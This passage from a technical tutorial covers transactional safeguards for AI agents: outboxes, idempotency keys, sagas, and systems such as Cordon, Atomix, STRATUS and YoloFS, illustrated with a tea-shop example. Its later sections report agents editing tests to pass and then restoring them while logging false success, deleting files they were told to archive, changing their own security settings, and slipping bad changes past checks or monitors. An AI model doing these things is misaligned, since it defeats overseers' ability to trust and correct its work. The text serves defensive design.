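If an action fits both of the first two rows, delay is better because an abort then leaves nothing to repair. An action can also change rows over time. If the courier allows cancellation only until six in the evening, the booking moves to the auction bid's row after that. A manager who reviews the diff the next morning can no longer reject it without consequences, so the approval request should expire before the cancellation deadline.

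Someone has to classify each tool by the kind of effect it has, and a mistake can let through actions that should have been stopped. In *Atomix*, Mohammadi, Potamitis and colleagues (2026) put a small piece of code called an adapter in front of each tool to declare its class. When they deliberately misclassified email, 300 of the 500 emails that the system should have stopped were sent, compared with none when email was classified correctly. It is therefore safest to treat an unfamiliar tool like the auction bid until someone has examined it.

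### The outbox

For the tea notice, the outbox works like this:

1. The agent calls the tool that posts to the team channel. The monitor stores the channel and the text in the outbox and replies that the notice is queued.
2. The monitor evaluates φ, with the outbox as part of s′, and obtains any approval it needs.
3. The monitor commits the new prices and marks the notice as ready in the same database transaction. A crash therefore can't leave the prices changed and the notice forgotten.
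4. A separate program, the sender, posts every notice that is ready. It marks each one as sent when the chat service confirms it.

The wording of the reply in step 1 affects what the agent does next. If the agent reads "sent" after queuing a refund, it may tell the customer that the money is on its way, even though the monitor may still abort. An error message will probably lead the agent to queue the notice again.

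Posting can also fail after the commit, for example because someone has deleted the channel. The sender can retry, but if that keeps failing, a person has to deal with it. If there are two messages, the first may go out and the second fail. Mohammadi and colleagues point out that no program running on top of the services can rule this out, because most email servers and web services have no prepare step. Atomix retries a limited number of times, then stops and records which messages went out and which didn't.

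### Lost replies and idempotency keys

Suppose the sender crashes after the chat service posts the notice but before marking it as sent. After a restart, the outbox still lists the notice as ready. Posting it again may give the team two notices, while giving up may leave them with none. Any call over a network has this problem, because the reply can get lost after the service has acted.

Some actions are idempotent, meaning that repeating them has the same result as doing them once. Setting a price to 4.20 is idempotent, but raising it by 5% is not. An idempotency key, which is an identifier that the sender attaches to a request, makes other actions safe to repeat. The service records the keys it has handled, and if one arrives again, it returns its earlier reply without repeating the action.

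In *UndoBench*, Sah, Sah and colleagues (2026) measured how agents cope with lost replies. They ran each of 12 simulated business workflows in pairs, once normally and once with a reply that disappeared after the service had made the change. Two small Llama models completed 84% of the normal runs. When the normal run succeeded, the paired run with a lost reply succeeded only 47% of the time. Simple retrying produced a duplicate effect in 53% of trials.

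Adding keys to every request reduced the duplicates only to 45%, because three of the 12 services checked the keys. Of the other nine workflows, six had no protection, and in three a repeat did no harm, for instance because the database refused to apply the same schema change twice.

Newer models did no better on their own. With simple retrying, Gemini 3.8 Flash and GLM-5.2 recovered in 21% of the pairs where the normal run succeeded, and adding keys raised this to 33%. Making all 12 services check keys raised it to 97%, with no duplicates, so most of the problem was in the services, not the models. The proportion of real services that check keys may be quite different, but a shop can test its own services by sending the same request twice with the same key to a test account.

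If a service ignores keys, the harness can check what the first attempt did before it retries. On four workflows, this raised recovery after a lost reply from 43% to 75%. Checking first helped less when a failure interrupted a change with several parts, recovering 26% where retries and keys recovered nothing. All of those recoveries came from one workflow, where the check showed that the new version of a service was already running and only the traffic still had to be moved. In another workflow, Git had left a lock file that blocked further attempts, and the recovery method had no permitted way to remove it.

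How the key is generated also matters. Bob received two payments because the model made up a new reference number after the restore. Sah and colleagues compute the key from the task, the tool and the arguments. This gives the same key after a restart, but it also merges two identical payments the user wanted, and it gives a new key if the model rewords the payment description. An outbox avoids both problems for its own retries by storing one random key with each entry. It doesn't help if a restored agent writes a new request for a payment already sent, which is the problem ACRFence is meant to solve.

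### When the agent needs the real reply

An outbox can't hold a call whose result the agent needs, such as a card charge that the bank must accept before the warehouse packs the order.

Splitting the call into a reservation and a later confirmation often solves this. For example, many card processors can reserve an amount first and collect it later. The agent gets a real answer from the reservation, the monitor collects the money at commit, and an abort releases the reservation. This pattern, called Try-Confirm-Cancel, works only if the service supports it and the reservation lasts longer than the review.

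Without such a service, the agent can make the call immediately if a compensating action exists. Atomix does this with hotel and flight bookings, so the agent receives the provider's real confirmation. Only the confirmation email waits for the commit.

Another solution is to split the task. The monitor commits the work so far, makes the outside call under a separate approval, and starts a new task with the reply as part of s. But if the second task fails, aborting it won't undo the first. None of these solutions works for the auction bid, so the manager has to approve it in advance with a limit, such as "lot 212, up to 6.50 a kilo".

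### Sagas

Garcia-Molina and Salem introduced sagas in 1987 for long-running database work. A saga divides a task into steps T₁, …, Tₙ, each of which commits separately. Each step that may need undoing has a compensation, C₁ for T₁ and so on. If a step fails after the first j have succeeded, the system runs their compensations in reverse. The whole task therefore ends in one of two ways, provided that the compensations succeed:

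T₁, T₂, …, Tₙ or T₁, …, Tⱼ, Cⱼ, …, C₁

Suppose a café orders 40 tins of Darjeeling at 4.20 each, and the agent handles the order.

| Step | Action | Compensation |
|---|---|---|
| T₁ | Take 40 tins out of stock | C₁: add 40 tins to stock |
| T₂ | Charge the café 168.00 | C₂: refund 168.00 |
| T₃ | Book a courier | C₃: cancel the booking |
| T₄ | Email the café | None; the email waits in the outbox until the other steps succeed |

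If no courier is available, T₃ fails, and the system first refunds the money and then returns the tins to stock. It undoes the steps in reverse order because later steps can depend on earlier ones. If it returned the tins first, another customer could buy them before the café got its refund.

A compensation doesn't restore a snapshot. Suppose T₁ reduced the shop's stock from 50 tins to 10, and a colleague then sold 3. C₁ adds 40 to the remaining 7, which gives 47. Restoring the old figure of 50 would count three tins that have left the shop.

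Other people can see the intermediate states. Between T₁ and C₁, a customer who wants 20 tins finds only 10 and goes elsewhere, and C₁ doesn't bring back that sale. The café sees a charge and a refund on its bank statement. The shop can reduce the risk of losing the sale by listing the tins as reserved instead of gone, so that the customer knows to ask again.

This makes a saga weaker than a database transaction. *Agentic Transaction* (Sun, Wang and Li, 2026) proposes a version of atomicity for agents in which effects become visible only after the whole task succeeds, and a failed task's recoverable effects are rolled back or compensated. These two requirements conflict for any outside effect that needs compensation, because it was already visible before the task failed.

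### A refund that fails

Suppose T₃ has failed and the refund C₂ times out. It's unclear whether the café has its money, so the system repeats the request with the same key. This time the card processor replies that the café has closed its account, so more retries won't help.

C₁ can still run after the refund fails, because the shop now owes the café money rather than tea. If the system stopped at the failed refund, 40 tins would also stay out of stock. After running C₁, the system should pass the case to a person, along with the amount owed, the key it used, and a list of which steps and compensations succeeded. The manager can then pay the café by bank transfer. Atomix handles such cases similarly, marking the result as unresolved and reporting it to an operator. Letting the agent improvise is riskier, since it might send the refund to another account, and nobody has prepared a compensation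 for that action.

Booking the courier before charging the café would have avoided the refund, because if no courier was available, there would be no payment to return. If the charge then fails, the shop loses at most a cancellation fee. In general, the steps that are hardest to reverse should come last. An agent chooses its steps as it goes, but the monitor can enforce this sequence by blocking a charge until the log contains a courier booking for the same order.

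There is little evidence on how agents handle failed compensations. Sah and colleagues list failure during compensation as one of the points where a fault can occur, but they didn't test it. They also left sagas out of their comparison because their tools had no compensations.

### How Cordon works

Cordon, the system by Chen and colleagues discussed earlier, combines an outbox with staged files and a record of where information came from.

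Cordon intercepts each tool call before the tool runs. Every call that changes something must belong to the task's transaction. If a tool can't describe what it affects, Cordon either blocks it or records that the call crossed the boundary. File changes go into shadow state, Cordon's name for staging, and messages go into the outbox. Each outbox entry holds the message's destination, content, authority for sending, idempotency key, status, and a link to the lineage graph.

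The lineage graph records which results the agent used to produce others. Cordon gives every result an identifier, whether it is a file's contents, a command's output or a summary. When a later operation uses a result, Cordon adds an arrow from the old result to the new one. In the outage example, the arrows run from the log with the API key to the summary, and from the summary to the message. A filter that searches the message for the key would miss an encoded copy, but the graph would still show the path from the log to the message.

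Before a commit, Cordon checks nine conditions on the whole transaction. For instance, no path may lead from a secret to an unauthorised destination, untrusted input may not justify a sensitive change unless the current constraints allow it, and an approval covers only one action, one destination and a limited time. If the conditions hold, Cordon writes a manifest listing the staged changes, deletions and messages, then applies the file changes and releases the messages.

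The manifest and the status records determine what Cordon does after a crash.

| Situation at the crash | What Cordon does on restart |
|---|---|
| Task prepared, no record of a command having run | Aborts |
| Command partly run | Asks for manual review, because it can't tell how far the command got |
| Check in progress | Runs the check again |
| Commit in progress | Finishes if the staged files and targets match the manifest; otherwise rolls back |
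| Message already dispatched | Doesn't resend it without evidence that the first attempt failed |

The rule for dispatched messages favours a missing message over a duplicate. That is right for a payment, but for a tea notice a duplicate would be less of a nuisance than a missing message.

The outbox has a gap for commands that need the internet. Cordon blocks network access by default, but it lets commands from tools that declare a need for a connection reach approved hosts through a proxy, and it logs the traffic. Those requests apparently leave at once, so an abort can't stop them.

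### What the 45 risky workflows show

Chen and colleagues built a test of 45 workflows, one for each combination of nine kinds of existing defence and five kinds of risk. The risks were writes to sensitive files, the same writes hidden inside a command, messages containing a secret, uploads of data derived from a secret, and mass deletion. All runs used the model DeepSeek-V4-Pro in one commercial agent.

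| Set-up | Stopped before commit | Noticed only afterwards | Missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| No protection | 0 | 0 | 45 |
| Adapters imitating existing defences | 14 | 5 | 26 |
| Cordon | 45 | 0 | 0 |

In one workflow, the agent read a setup note and ran a helper command that looked routine but added data to the SSH configuration. The staged file change revealed the problem. In another, a clean-up command stayed inside its permitted directory but deleted more files than the policy allowed.

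Cordon's developers wrote the workflows and the imitations, and Cordon's nine conditions define what counts as a violation in such tests. Much as with Soteria, the perfect score therefore shows that Cordon enforces its own rules. It gives little evidence of how Cordon would handle a kind of harm its developers hadn't considered.

The paper gives no false-alarm rate. All 45 workflows were risky, so a monitor that blocked everything would also have scored 45. Separate tests on parts of two ordinary benchmarks make such over-blocking unlikely. On τ-bench, which simulates customer service, the agent completed 87.5% of tasks without Cordon and 90.0% with it. On Terminal-Bench, it completed every task with and without Cordon. But these scores don't count unnecessary approval requests, and a task can still succeed after several of them. The lineage graph could easily cause such requests, because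 a summary that leaves out the API key still has a path from the log. A fairer test would pair each risky workflow with a harmless version, such as the same outage with no key in the log.

### Atomix and agents that work at the same time

Cordon's checks cover a single task. Atomix also handles several agents using the same services, where a queued message can become wrong before it is sent. Suppose one agent cancels a café's order while another changes the order's delivery address and queues an email confirming the new address. If both finish, the café gets a delivery confirmation for a cancelled order.

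Atomix gives work a number, its epoch, which fixes its place in the queue. When an agent has finished all the calls in a transaction, Atomix seals it, so that nothing more can join. Each resource r, such as an order, has a frontier. The frontier reaches e only when every transaction on r with a lower number has committed or aborted. A transaction T with number e(T) may commit only if

frontier(r) ≥ e(T) for every resource r that T has read or changed.

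If the cancellation has number 7 and the address change has number 8, the address change has to wait. Once the cancellation commits, Atomix detects that the order has changed since the second agent read it. It aborts the address change, discards the email and has the agent try again on the cancelled order. An agent that works on a different order doesn't have to wait.

On an abort, Atomix discards held messages and runs the compensations for calls that have already gone out, in reverse order. These guarantees hold only if every call goes through an adapter, the adapters describe the tools correctly, and the program that runs the agents moves the frontiers only when earlier work has finished. In one test, 66 of 200 conflicts got through because the adapters named only part of the affected data. The current version runs as a single process, so it doesn't protect agents spread over several servers.

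Mohammadi and colleagues tested the outbox by aborting tasks after the agent had asked to send an email. They ran 100 trials for each of five causes of an abort, including a failed tool, a timeout and out-of-date data. A good method sends none of these emails.

| Method | Emails sent despite the abort, out of 500 |
|---|---|
| No transactions | 500 |
| Saga | 400 |
| Restoring a checkpoint and replaying | 200 |
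| Try-Confirm-Cancel | 0 |
| Log-based rollback with locks | 0 |
| Atomix | 0 |

Every method also delivered all 500 emails it should have sent. The saga did badly because it sends first and compensates later, and an email can't be unsent. The two older methods matched Atomix, so the important step is holding the message back. Atomix's advantage over them is convenience, since it needs 17 lines of code per tool, compared with 50 for Try-Confirm-Cancel and 30 for log-based rollback.

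It is less clear how much Atomix helps with recovering from errors. On 30 shop tasks with GPT-4.1, the researchers made tool calls fail with a probability of 30%. Atomix finished 57% of tasks with no leftover or duplicate effects, compared with 53% for restoring a checkpoint and replaying, a difference of one task. The other methods reached at most 7%. The researchers wrote their own versions of all these methods, so the figures don't describe any commercial product.

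### STRATUS and repairs on a live system

Staging is rarely possible when an agent has to repair a cloud service that is already failing, because the repair has to happen on the live system. Chen, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *STRATUS*, a different group from Cordon's, let the agent try a repair there and undo it if things get worse. They measure the severity of a state s as

μ(s) = w₁·A + w₂·V + w₃·L

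where A is the number of active alerts, V the number of broken service agreements, L the number of unhealthy machines, and the weights w₁, w₂ and w₃ are positive. A complete outage counts as infinite. A repair that takes the system from s to s′ may stay only if the system hasn't crashed and μ(s′) ≤ μ(s). Otherwise an undo program restores s.

This is a before-and-after specification, and the guarantee follows from it by induction. If the severity starts at b, the first repair either leaves it at b or lower, or is undone, which returns it to b. The same holds for each later repair, so the severity never exceeds b between repairs. The researchers call this transactional no-regression. It doesn't guarantee improvement, since a repair that changes nothing also passes.

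The proof assumes that every undo is exact and that only one agent makes changes at a time. STRATUS also limits each repair to 20 commands to keep the risky period short. It records the earlier configuration of everything the agent changes and restores these configurations in reverse order. It refuses actions that cannot be undone, and it replaces file deletions with moves to a backup disk. Chen, Pan and colleagues acknowledge that an exact undo is still difficult for an application's own data and for interactions with outside systems.

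The qualification "between repairs" also matters. In one of the paper's examples, an upgrade raises the severity from 15 to 22 before lowering it to 11. The other agents see only 15 and 11, but customers use the service throughout and experience the 22, much as the tea customer saw too few tins. There is also no frame condition, so if an agent emptied a table that no alert covers, μ would stay the same and the repair would pass.

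STRATUS showed that undoing failed attempts helps agents solve problems. With GPT-4o, it solved nine of 13 repair problems from the benchmark AIOpsLab. It solved three when it retried without undoing the failed attempt, and two with only one attempt. The best competing agent solved six. On 18 problems from another benchmark, ITBench, STRATUS had a success rate of 50%, compared with 9% for the benchmark's own agent. But in eight of those problems it took advantage of a quirk of the test. Restarting a failed component made the simulated fault disappear, though a restart wouldn't fix a real configuration error.

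The review *Advancements in Cloud-Native Systems* (2026) includes STRATUS among practices whose evidence comes mainly from code repositories and test systems. The single-writer assumption would be hard to maintain on a production system. Suppose the agent records that a service has three servers, and an automatic scaling program adds two more during the repair to serve arriving customers. If the repair then fails, an undo that restores the recorded number removes the two added servers when the service needs them. Atomix would make the later of two conflicting changes wait or start again, but only if the scaling program also went through its adapters.

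## Harm that a before-and-after check does not see

Even with a complete snapshot and an accurate diff, φ can be true after a harmful session. An agent may have read a secret without changing anything, or reversed a change before the session ended. The harm may also come later, from a committed file that runs next week or from many small changes that add up.

### Reads that leave no difference

If an agent opens the tea shop's list of supplier prices, s and s′ are identical, so no comparison of the two can reveal it. YoloFS controls such reads in advance with one of five policies for each path:

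| Policy | Reading or running the file | Changing it |
|---|---|---|
| allow | Allowed | Allowed |
| write-ask | Allowed | User decides |
| read-only | Allowed | Denied |
| ask | User decides | User decides |
| deny | Denied | Denied |

A path without a policy inherits the policy of the nearest directory above it. The shop could set its project directory to "allow" and the subdirectory `suppliers` to "deny", which would block access to every file in `suppliers`. When a command tries to access a path set to "ask", YoloFS suspends the command and shows the user the path, the operation and the program's name. The user's answer can apply once or become a rule.

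The policy applies to the file, whether the agent opens it with an editing tool, `cat` or a Python script. This prevents a common failure. In 77 of the 290 reports that Zhong and colleagues collected, restrictions on the harness's own tools failed because the agent could use the shell instead.

By default, YoloFS asks about access to the user's home directory but not to the project, so an agent can read passwords in a project's `.env` file unless somebody adds a rule. OpenAI's *Permissions* gives an example of such a rule for the coding agent Codex. The rule makes the project writable but denies access to every `.env` file in it. If the task doesn't need the secrets, removing them before the agent starts is safer still. The cloud version of Codex does this, making secrets available only while the environment is being set up, according to OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*.

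Some tasks need a secret. A program may have to read a password to connect to a test database, and a path policy can't distinguish that from reading the password to leak it. The monitor can allow the read but restrict what follows. *SafetyDrift* (2026) records the most sensitive data an agent has read. Reading credentials raises the agent's risk level, and an irreversible network request after that counts as a violation. This is cruder than Cordon's lineage graph because it treats every later request as suspect, whether or not the request contains the password.

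The record also has to cover all the agents working on a task. *OpenAgentFlow* (2026) describes how one agent can read from a sensitive source and another can later write related values into a different application. If each agent had a separate record, the read and the write would each look harmless.

### Changes reversed during the session

Some agents in Zhong and colleagues' reports changed a test so that it would pass, instead of fixing the program. If an agent leaves the altered test in place, the change appears in the diff. But an agent could restore the test after the run and write "All tests pass" in the changelog, leaving only that false line in the diff.

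Most reversed changes do no harm in staging, because nobody outside the session saw them. The altered test matters because the result the agent got from it remains at the end. The monitor can avoid relying on that result by running the tests itself on s′. It can also make the test files read-only for the session, so even a temporary edit fails.

A read-only policy doesn't help with files the agent has to edit. For those, the monitor can compare the snapshots that YoloFS takes after each command. This reveals a change that a later command reverses, but not one that a single script makes and reverses.

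### Committed files that act later

In an example from Zhong and colleagues, a malicious script renames itself to `.bashrc`, which a shell runs when it starts. The diff shows one renamed file. If the user commits the change, the script runs the next time the user opens a shell, with the user's permissions and outside staging. Git hooks (scripts that Git runs at certain points), package-manager settings and database triggers can also act after the commit.

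The tea task's frame condition rejects any such change because only the prices and CHANGELOG.md may differ. A programming task needs a separate rule for files that run by themselves, since the agent may have good reason to edit almost anything. Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode* lists protected paths for Claude Code, including `.git`, `.vscode`, `.npmrc` and the shell's startup files. When the agent tries to write to one, Claude Code asks the user in manual mode, sends the request to a classifier in auto mode, and allows the write in the mode that bypasses permissions.

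No list can cover everything that runs later, because that includes ordinary source code. The monitor can start the staged program in a disposable copy of the system, open a new shell there, and compute a second diff of the resulting changes. This would expose a startup script that adds a login key immediately, but not one that waits several days.

Delayed harm also affects how long the shop should keep its snapshots, because a snapshot that is deleted when the session ends can't help a user who notices the harm later. In the cases where Zhong and colleagues could tell whether and when the user noticed the harm, the user noticed at once in 83% and later in 10%. In the other 8%, the user never noticed, and security researchers reported the problem.

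An agent's saved notes can also cause harm later, because the agent reads them in its next session. *Correct Precedents Induce Policy Violations in On-Device LLM Agents* (2026) cites research in which notes written after harmless sessions turned a one-time permission into a standing rule. Suppose the manager once lets the agent post a notice without review, and the agent saves "Notices don't need review". Every file in that session's diff may be correct except this note, so the monitor should show changes to the agent's memory in full.

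It is less clear how much memory contributes to unsafe behaviour in general. *Remembering More, Risking More* (2026) gave agents with and without memory the same sequence of emails, and those without memory consistently produced fewer unsafe responses. But the mix of emails changed over time, and the paper cautions that the curves of unsafe responses over time don't by themselves show that accumulated memories caused the difference.

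### Changes that the rule wrongly permits

Suppose the shop asks an agent to archive last year's invoices, and φ requires only that the invoices are no longer in the current folder. An agent that deletes them satisfies φ. Zhong and colleagues found an agent that deleted files it had been told to archive. φ should also require every invoice to exist in the archive with the same hash as before.

Other omissions are harder to fix because the necessary fact isn't in the data. If the shop has promised a hotel that the price of its Assam will stay at 5.00 until December, the tea rule requires the agent to break that promise. The agent may not object either, as in the YoloFS tests, where it accepted damage that looked like part of the job. The shop has to record the agreed price where φ can refer to it, or ask someone who knows about the promise.

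Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the nine conditions in Cordon are not a complete theory of agent safety. Any φ will need corrections. Since φ depends only on s and s′, the shop can test a corrected version on the states saved from earlier sessions without running the agent again. The test shows which past mistakes the new version would have stopped and which good commits it would have blocked.

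### Small changes that add up

A limit on each session doesn't limit the total. Suppose φ allows an agent to raise any price by at most 5% per session. If it raises the Darjeeling by the full 5% in ten sessions, the price goes from 4.00 to 6.52:

1.05¹⁰ − 1 ≈ 0.63, a rise of 63%

Each session passes because it starts from the price that the previous one committed. A limit of c per session allows a total rise of (1 + c)ⁿ − 1 after n sessions, which has no upper bound. Limits on deletion have the same problem. An agent that deletes 5% of the files in each of ten sessions leaves about 60% of them.

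Neither YoloFS nor Cordon prevents this by default. YoloFS compares the staged files with the base, which changes with every commit. Cordon starts a new transaction for each new task, which resets any limit on deletions per transaction.

The remedy is to compare s′ with a fixed baseline as well as with s. Let b be a saved state from 1 January, and let pᵢ(b) be the price of product i in it. The shop keeps the 5% limit per session and adds a limit on the total:

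p′ᵢ ≤ 1.10 × pᵢ(b)

The first session can raise the Darjeeling from 4.00 to 4.20. The second would raise it to 4.41, which is within 5% of 4.20 but above the total limit of 4.40, so the monitor aborts. The price stays at or below 4.40 until a person sets a new baseline, however many sessions follow. The choice of baseline date matters because each new baseline allows another 10% increase, and four a year would still allow a total increase of 46%.

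A new product, such as a tea that the shop adds in March, has no price in b, so the monitor can use the first price that a person approved. An agent could get around the limit by deleting a product and adding it again under a new id. To prevent this, the monitor can match products by barcode or require approval for any replacement.

A baseline doesn't work for things that leave the shop, such as refunds and messages. Ten refunds of 50 may each be within a limit of 50 but add up to 500, so the monitor needs a running total of what it has released. All sessions have to share that total and update it in the same transaction as the commit. Otherwise, two sessions could both spend the last 50.

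### Trying again until the check passes

Suppose an agent's attempt at a task is good with probability 0.3 and bad with probability 0.7. The check wrongly passes 20% of bad attempts and wrongly rejects 5% of good ones. For a single attempt:

- a, the probability that it is good and passes, is 0.3 × 0.95 = 0.285.
- b, the probability that it is bad and passes, is 0.7 × 0.2 = 0.14.
- The monitor rejects it with probability 1 − a − b = 0.575.

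One attempt therefore commits harm 14% of the time. If the monitor restores s after each rejection and lets the agent try again, up to N times, then:

P(harm) = b / (a + b) × (1 − (1 − a − b)ᴺ)

Iyengar (2026), in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, derives the corresponding formula for a correct result, with *a* instead of *b* in the numerator. The paper is about choosing among candidate answers that have passed a check, but the same calculation applies to an agent that stops at its first accepted attempt.

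| Attempts allowed | Harmful commit | Good commit | No commit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 14% | 28.5% | 57.5% |
| 2 | 22% | 45% | 33% |
| 3 | 27% | 54% | 19% |
| 5 | 31% | 63% | 6% |
| No limit | 33% | 67% | 0% |

In every row, about a third of the commits are harmful. Retrying doesn't make an individual commit worse, but it turns rejections into commits, and about a third of those are harmful too, so the shop gets more damage along with more finished work. *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (2024) argued that retrying has this limit in any domain where the check accepts some wrong results.

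To lower the ceiling, the shop has to make the check pass fewer bad attempts or use an agent that makes fewer. If the check passed only 2% of bad attempts, unlimited retries would end in harm 5% of the time. Never rejecting a good attempt would barely help, because retries would still end in harm 32% of the time.

The calculation assumes that attempts at a task are independent and that the probabilities stay the same. Real tasks differ in difficulty, which can make retrying much more dangerous. Suppose the agent succeeds 60% of the time on half of the tasks and never on the other half. The average success rate is still 30%, and one attempt still commits harm 14% of the time. But on the impossible tasks, only harmful attempts can pass the check, so unlimited retries always end in harm. Across all tasks, unlimited retries end in harm 56% of the time.

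In Iyengar's measurements, Llama-3-8B-Instruct solved each of 128 mathematics problems 27% of the time on average. If the problems had all been equally hard, ten tries would have produced at least one correct answer for 96% of them. The measured figure was 61%, because the model almost never solved 44 of the problems. Repeated rejection therefore suggests that the agent may be unable to do the task, and after two or three rejections it makes sense to hand it to a person.

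Adding more model judges may not help, because their mistakes overlap. In Iyengar's data, a third of the wrong answers to one set of mathematics problems were marked correct by at least six of eight judges.

Attempts within one session can also affect each other. *Correct Precedents* reports that an agent's correct decision on one item made a violation on a similar item more likely. Restoring s and starting a fresh session removes that effect, but it doesn't make a hard task easier.

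### Agents that learn from the check

The probabilities also change if the agent learns why the monitor rejected an attempt. Many harnesses let users add a hook, a program that runs before a tool call and can block it. *YUL* (2026) describes how the model receives the hook's message after a block and can try again with a corrected call.

The explanation can reduce harm or increase it. In the example above, two independent attempts end with a harmful change committed 22% of the time. If the explanation doubles the chance of a good second attempt to 60%, that figure falls to 19%. If the agent learns from it how to get bad changes past the check, so that 40% of them pass on the second attempt, the figure rises to 30%. An agent that learns of the 40-row limit, for example, might split a wrong 80-row update between two sessions.

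According to Anthropic, the model in most Claude Code sessions sees only the fixed message "Blocked by classifier" after a refusal. This gives it less information for getting around the check, but also less for fixing its mistake. A tea shop could explain failures of simple rules, such as wrong rounding, but withhold details of the checks it uses to detect evasion. The shop should also limit attempts per task rather than per session, so that a restart doesn't reset the count.

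Training an agent against the check has a stronger effect, because rewarding a pass reinforces any change that passes, including bad changes the check fails to detect. The 20% the shop measured beforehand may then be far too low. If the agent's bad attempts always passed, a single attempt would commit harm 70% of the time.

Model judges are particularly vulnerable to this. The review *Checking the Checkers* (2026) reports that one judge accepted 33.6% of wrong answers to mathematics problems. In another experiment, single symbols or stock opening phrases raised Llama-3-70B's average acceptance rate for wrong answers to 81%. An agent can learn such patterns in training without intending to deceive the judge. The shop should therefore keep the commit check out of the agent's training and plant known errors again whenever it adopts a new model.

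### Protecting the monitor

All of these additions fail if the agent can bypass or alter the monitor. Every change has to pass through the monitor, a condition known as complete mediation. The harness in *An Empirical Study of Harness Design for Coding Agents* (2026) has a shell tool, and according to the tool's instructions, the harness doesn't track which files a command has touched. A monitor that took its diff from that harness's list of changed files would miss every change made through the shell. The monitor has to compute the diff from the stored data instead.

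Even a monitor inside the operating system can miss unsafe actions. *ActPlane* (2026) tested such a monitor on 106 tasks in which an unprotected agent had done something unsafe. The monitor stopped the agent in 78 tasks and missed the unsafe action in the other 28. In some of the misses, it had a rule against the intended effect, but the agent achieved that effect by a route the monitor didn't observe, such as a database change inside a service's own container.

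A sandboxed command that cannot write to the user's home directory may still be able to do so through a local service running outside the sandbox, a route that is easy to overlook. When Codex's network proxy is active, it blocks connections to local sockets, which programs on the same machine use to communicate, unless the user has listed them.

The agent must also be unable to commit or approve its own changes. YoloFS enforces this in the kernel, which does not let any process running inside YoloFS commit changes, change rules or answer permission requests. Instructing the agent not to commit would be much weaker, since Zhong and colleagues found 38 reports in which a model ignored the user's instructions.

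The rule needs the same protection as the snapshots and the approver's login. Zhong and colleagues found agents that had changed their editor's security settings, which they could do because the settings were in the project. To prevent such changes, Codex keeps its `.codex` directory read-only even in a writable project. Claude Code also protects its `.claude` directory, but the approval prompt has an option to let the agent edit its settings for the rest of the session. A user who chooses that option to allow one edit also approves later edits that nobody has seen.

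An organisation can also stop users from changing the most important rules. OpenAI's *Running Codex safely* describes a separate file of administrator requirements that permits only the two sandboxed modes, so a user can't switch the sandbox off. If an agent's task is to revise φ itself, the monitor should check that session against the old φ, and a person should approve the new one before it takes effect.

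## What snapshots, checks and rollback cost in time and storage

If every change has to pass through the monitor, each one adds a little overhead. How much this slows the agent depends largely on when the monitor does its work. An agent spends much of a session waiting for the model's next reply, and a snapshot that finishes during that wait causes no delay.

| Cost | When it arises | Can it overlap with the model's reply? |
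|---|---|---|
| Snapshot or checkpoint | After a step | Yes, if no command is running |
| Slower file operations | During every command | No |
| Diff and check | After a command or at the end | Only if the model doesn't need to see the diff |
| Commit | At the end | No, because the agent has finished |
| Rollback | After a mistake | No, because the next step needs the restored state |
| Approval | Before a sensitive read or at the end | No, though the agent can work on another task |
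| Storage | Until someone deletes the snapshots | Causes no delay |

### Checkpoints and restores

Dong and colleagues timed DeltaBox and five alternatives in searches for fixes to bugs from SWE-bench, a benchmark drawn from real software projects. Each search averaged 26.4 checkpoints and 27.8 restores. Two of the alternatives, E2B and CubeSandbox, save and restore a whole virtual machine.

| Method | Mean checkpoint | Mean restore |
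|---|---|---|
| Copying files and replaying commands | 313.2 ms | 14,221 ms |
| Firecracker with disk snapshots | 647.9 ms | 2,568 ms |
| CRIU with file copies | 567.6 ms | 609.5 ms |
| CubeSandbox | 839.8 ms | 643.9 ms |
| E2B | 1,072 ms | 424.7 ms |
| DeltaBox | 10.83 ms | 1.86 ms |

DeltaBox's checkpoints didn't delay the agent, because the 10.83 ms of work was done while the agent waited for the model. Checkpoints and restores took 39–51% of the total time with E2B and CubeSandbox, and 1–2% with DeltaBox.

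This saving is possible because a step in these searches changes little, on average 12.2% of the process's memory and about 0.005% of its files. A full copy therefore moves about eight times as much memory and 20,000 times as much file data as necessary. DeltaBox takes 0.07 ms for the files and 8.87 ms to fork the process.

E2B and CubeSandbox also save only the changes, but they have to pause and resume a whole virtual machine, which adds time. Waiting for the agent to respond after the machine has resumed takes up 61% of an E2B restore. DeltaBox avoids this because its virtual machine keeps running while the process inside is replaced.

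DeltaBox restores checkpoints quickly by keeping frozen processes in memory. If it keeps one for every checkpoint, memory use grows 4.7-fold within 28 checkpoints and continues to rise until the machine runs out. DeltaBox can limit the number of frozen processes and restore the other checkpoints from disk, which takes 9.29 ms instead of 1.86 ms.

Crab instead reduces the number of checkpoints by detecting which steps changed anything. Wu and colleagues report that this cut checkpoint data by up to 87% and kept running time within 1.9% of a run without faults. In an example from Daytona, a company that sells sandboxes for agents, Crab skipped 87 of 100 Claude Code turns, saved only the files after five, and saved files and processes after eight. The two approaches could work together, since Crab avoids unnecessary checkpoints and DeltaBox makes each one faster.

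### How much the model's reply can hide

If a checkpoint takes c seconds and the model takes m seconds to reply, a checkpoint that starts with the model's turn delays the agent by

max(0, c − m)

A one-second checkpoint adds no delay if it runs during the eight seconds a model takes to reply, so even fairly slow mechanisms can be tolerable. In Dong and colleagues' test, CRIU with file copies needed 568 ms per checkpoint, but only 91 ms of delay remained after the overlap with the model's reply.

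Guo and colleagues compared Planarian with full snapshots of the same sandbox and found that the added running time depended on how long the agent waited for the model's reply. With a snapshot after every tool call, Planarian added 1% to the running time of nine system-administration tasks, and full snapshots added 20%. On 16 build and configuration tasks, Planarian added less than 3% and full snapshots added 59%, because full snapshots often took longer than the model's reply. In a tree search with two model calls per node, full snapshots took ten times as long as Planarian's, but the whole search was only 9% slower because most of the snapshot time overlapped with the longer waits.

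When a model asks for several tool calls at once, the harness runs them without waiting for another reply, so there is no wait between them in which to do the extra work. This is one reason Planarian added 3% to the total time on 50 tasks with a remote database. It also had to undo the changes at the end, which required sending extra SQL with each request. The extra SQL made requests take 1.3 times as long, but they were so short that this accounted for less than 0.3% of the total time.

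Taking fewer checkpoints also saves time. Inspect, the evaluation software from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), lets users set an interval, such as every third turn. For an agent that takes 200 steps, that interval would avoid about 133 checkpoints, saving 143 seconds at E2B's speed. But each rollback would then lose one good step on average, because the agent may take up to two good steps between the last checkpoint and the mistake. If repeating a step takes ten seconds, about 14 rollbacks would cancel out the time saved.

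### File operations, diffs and commits

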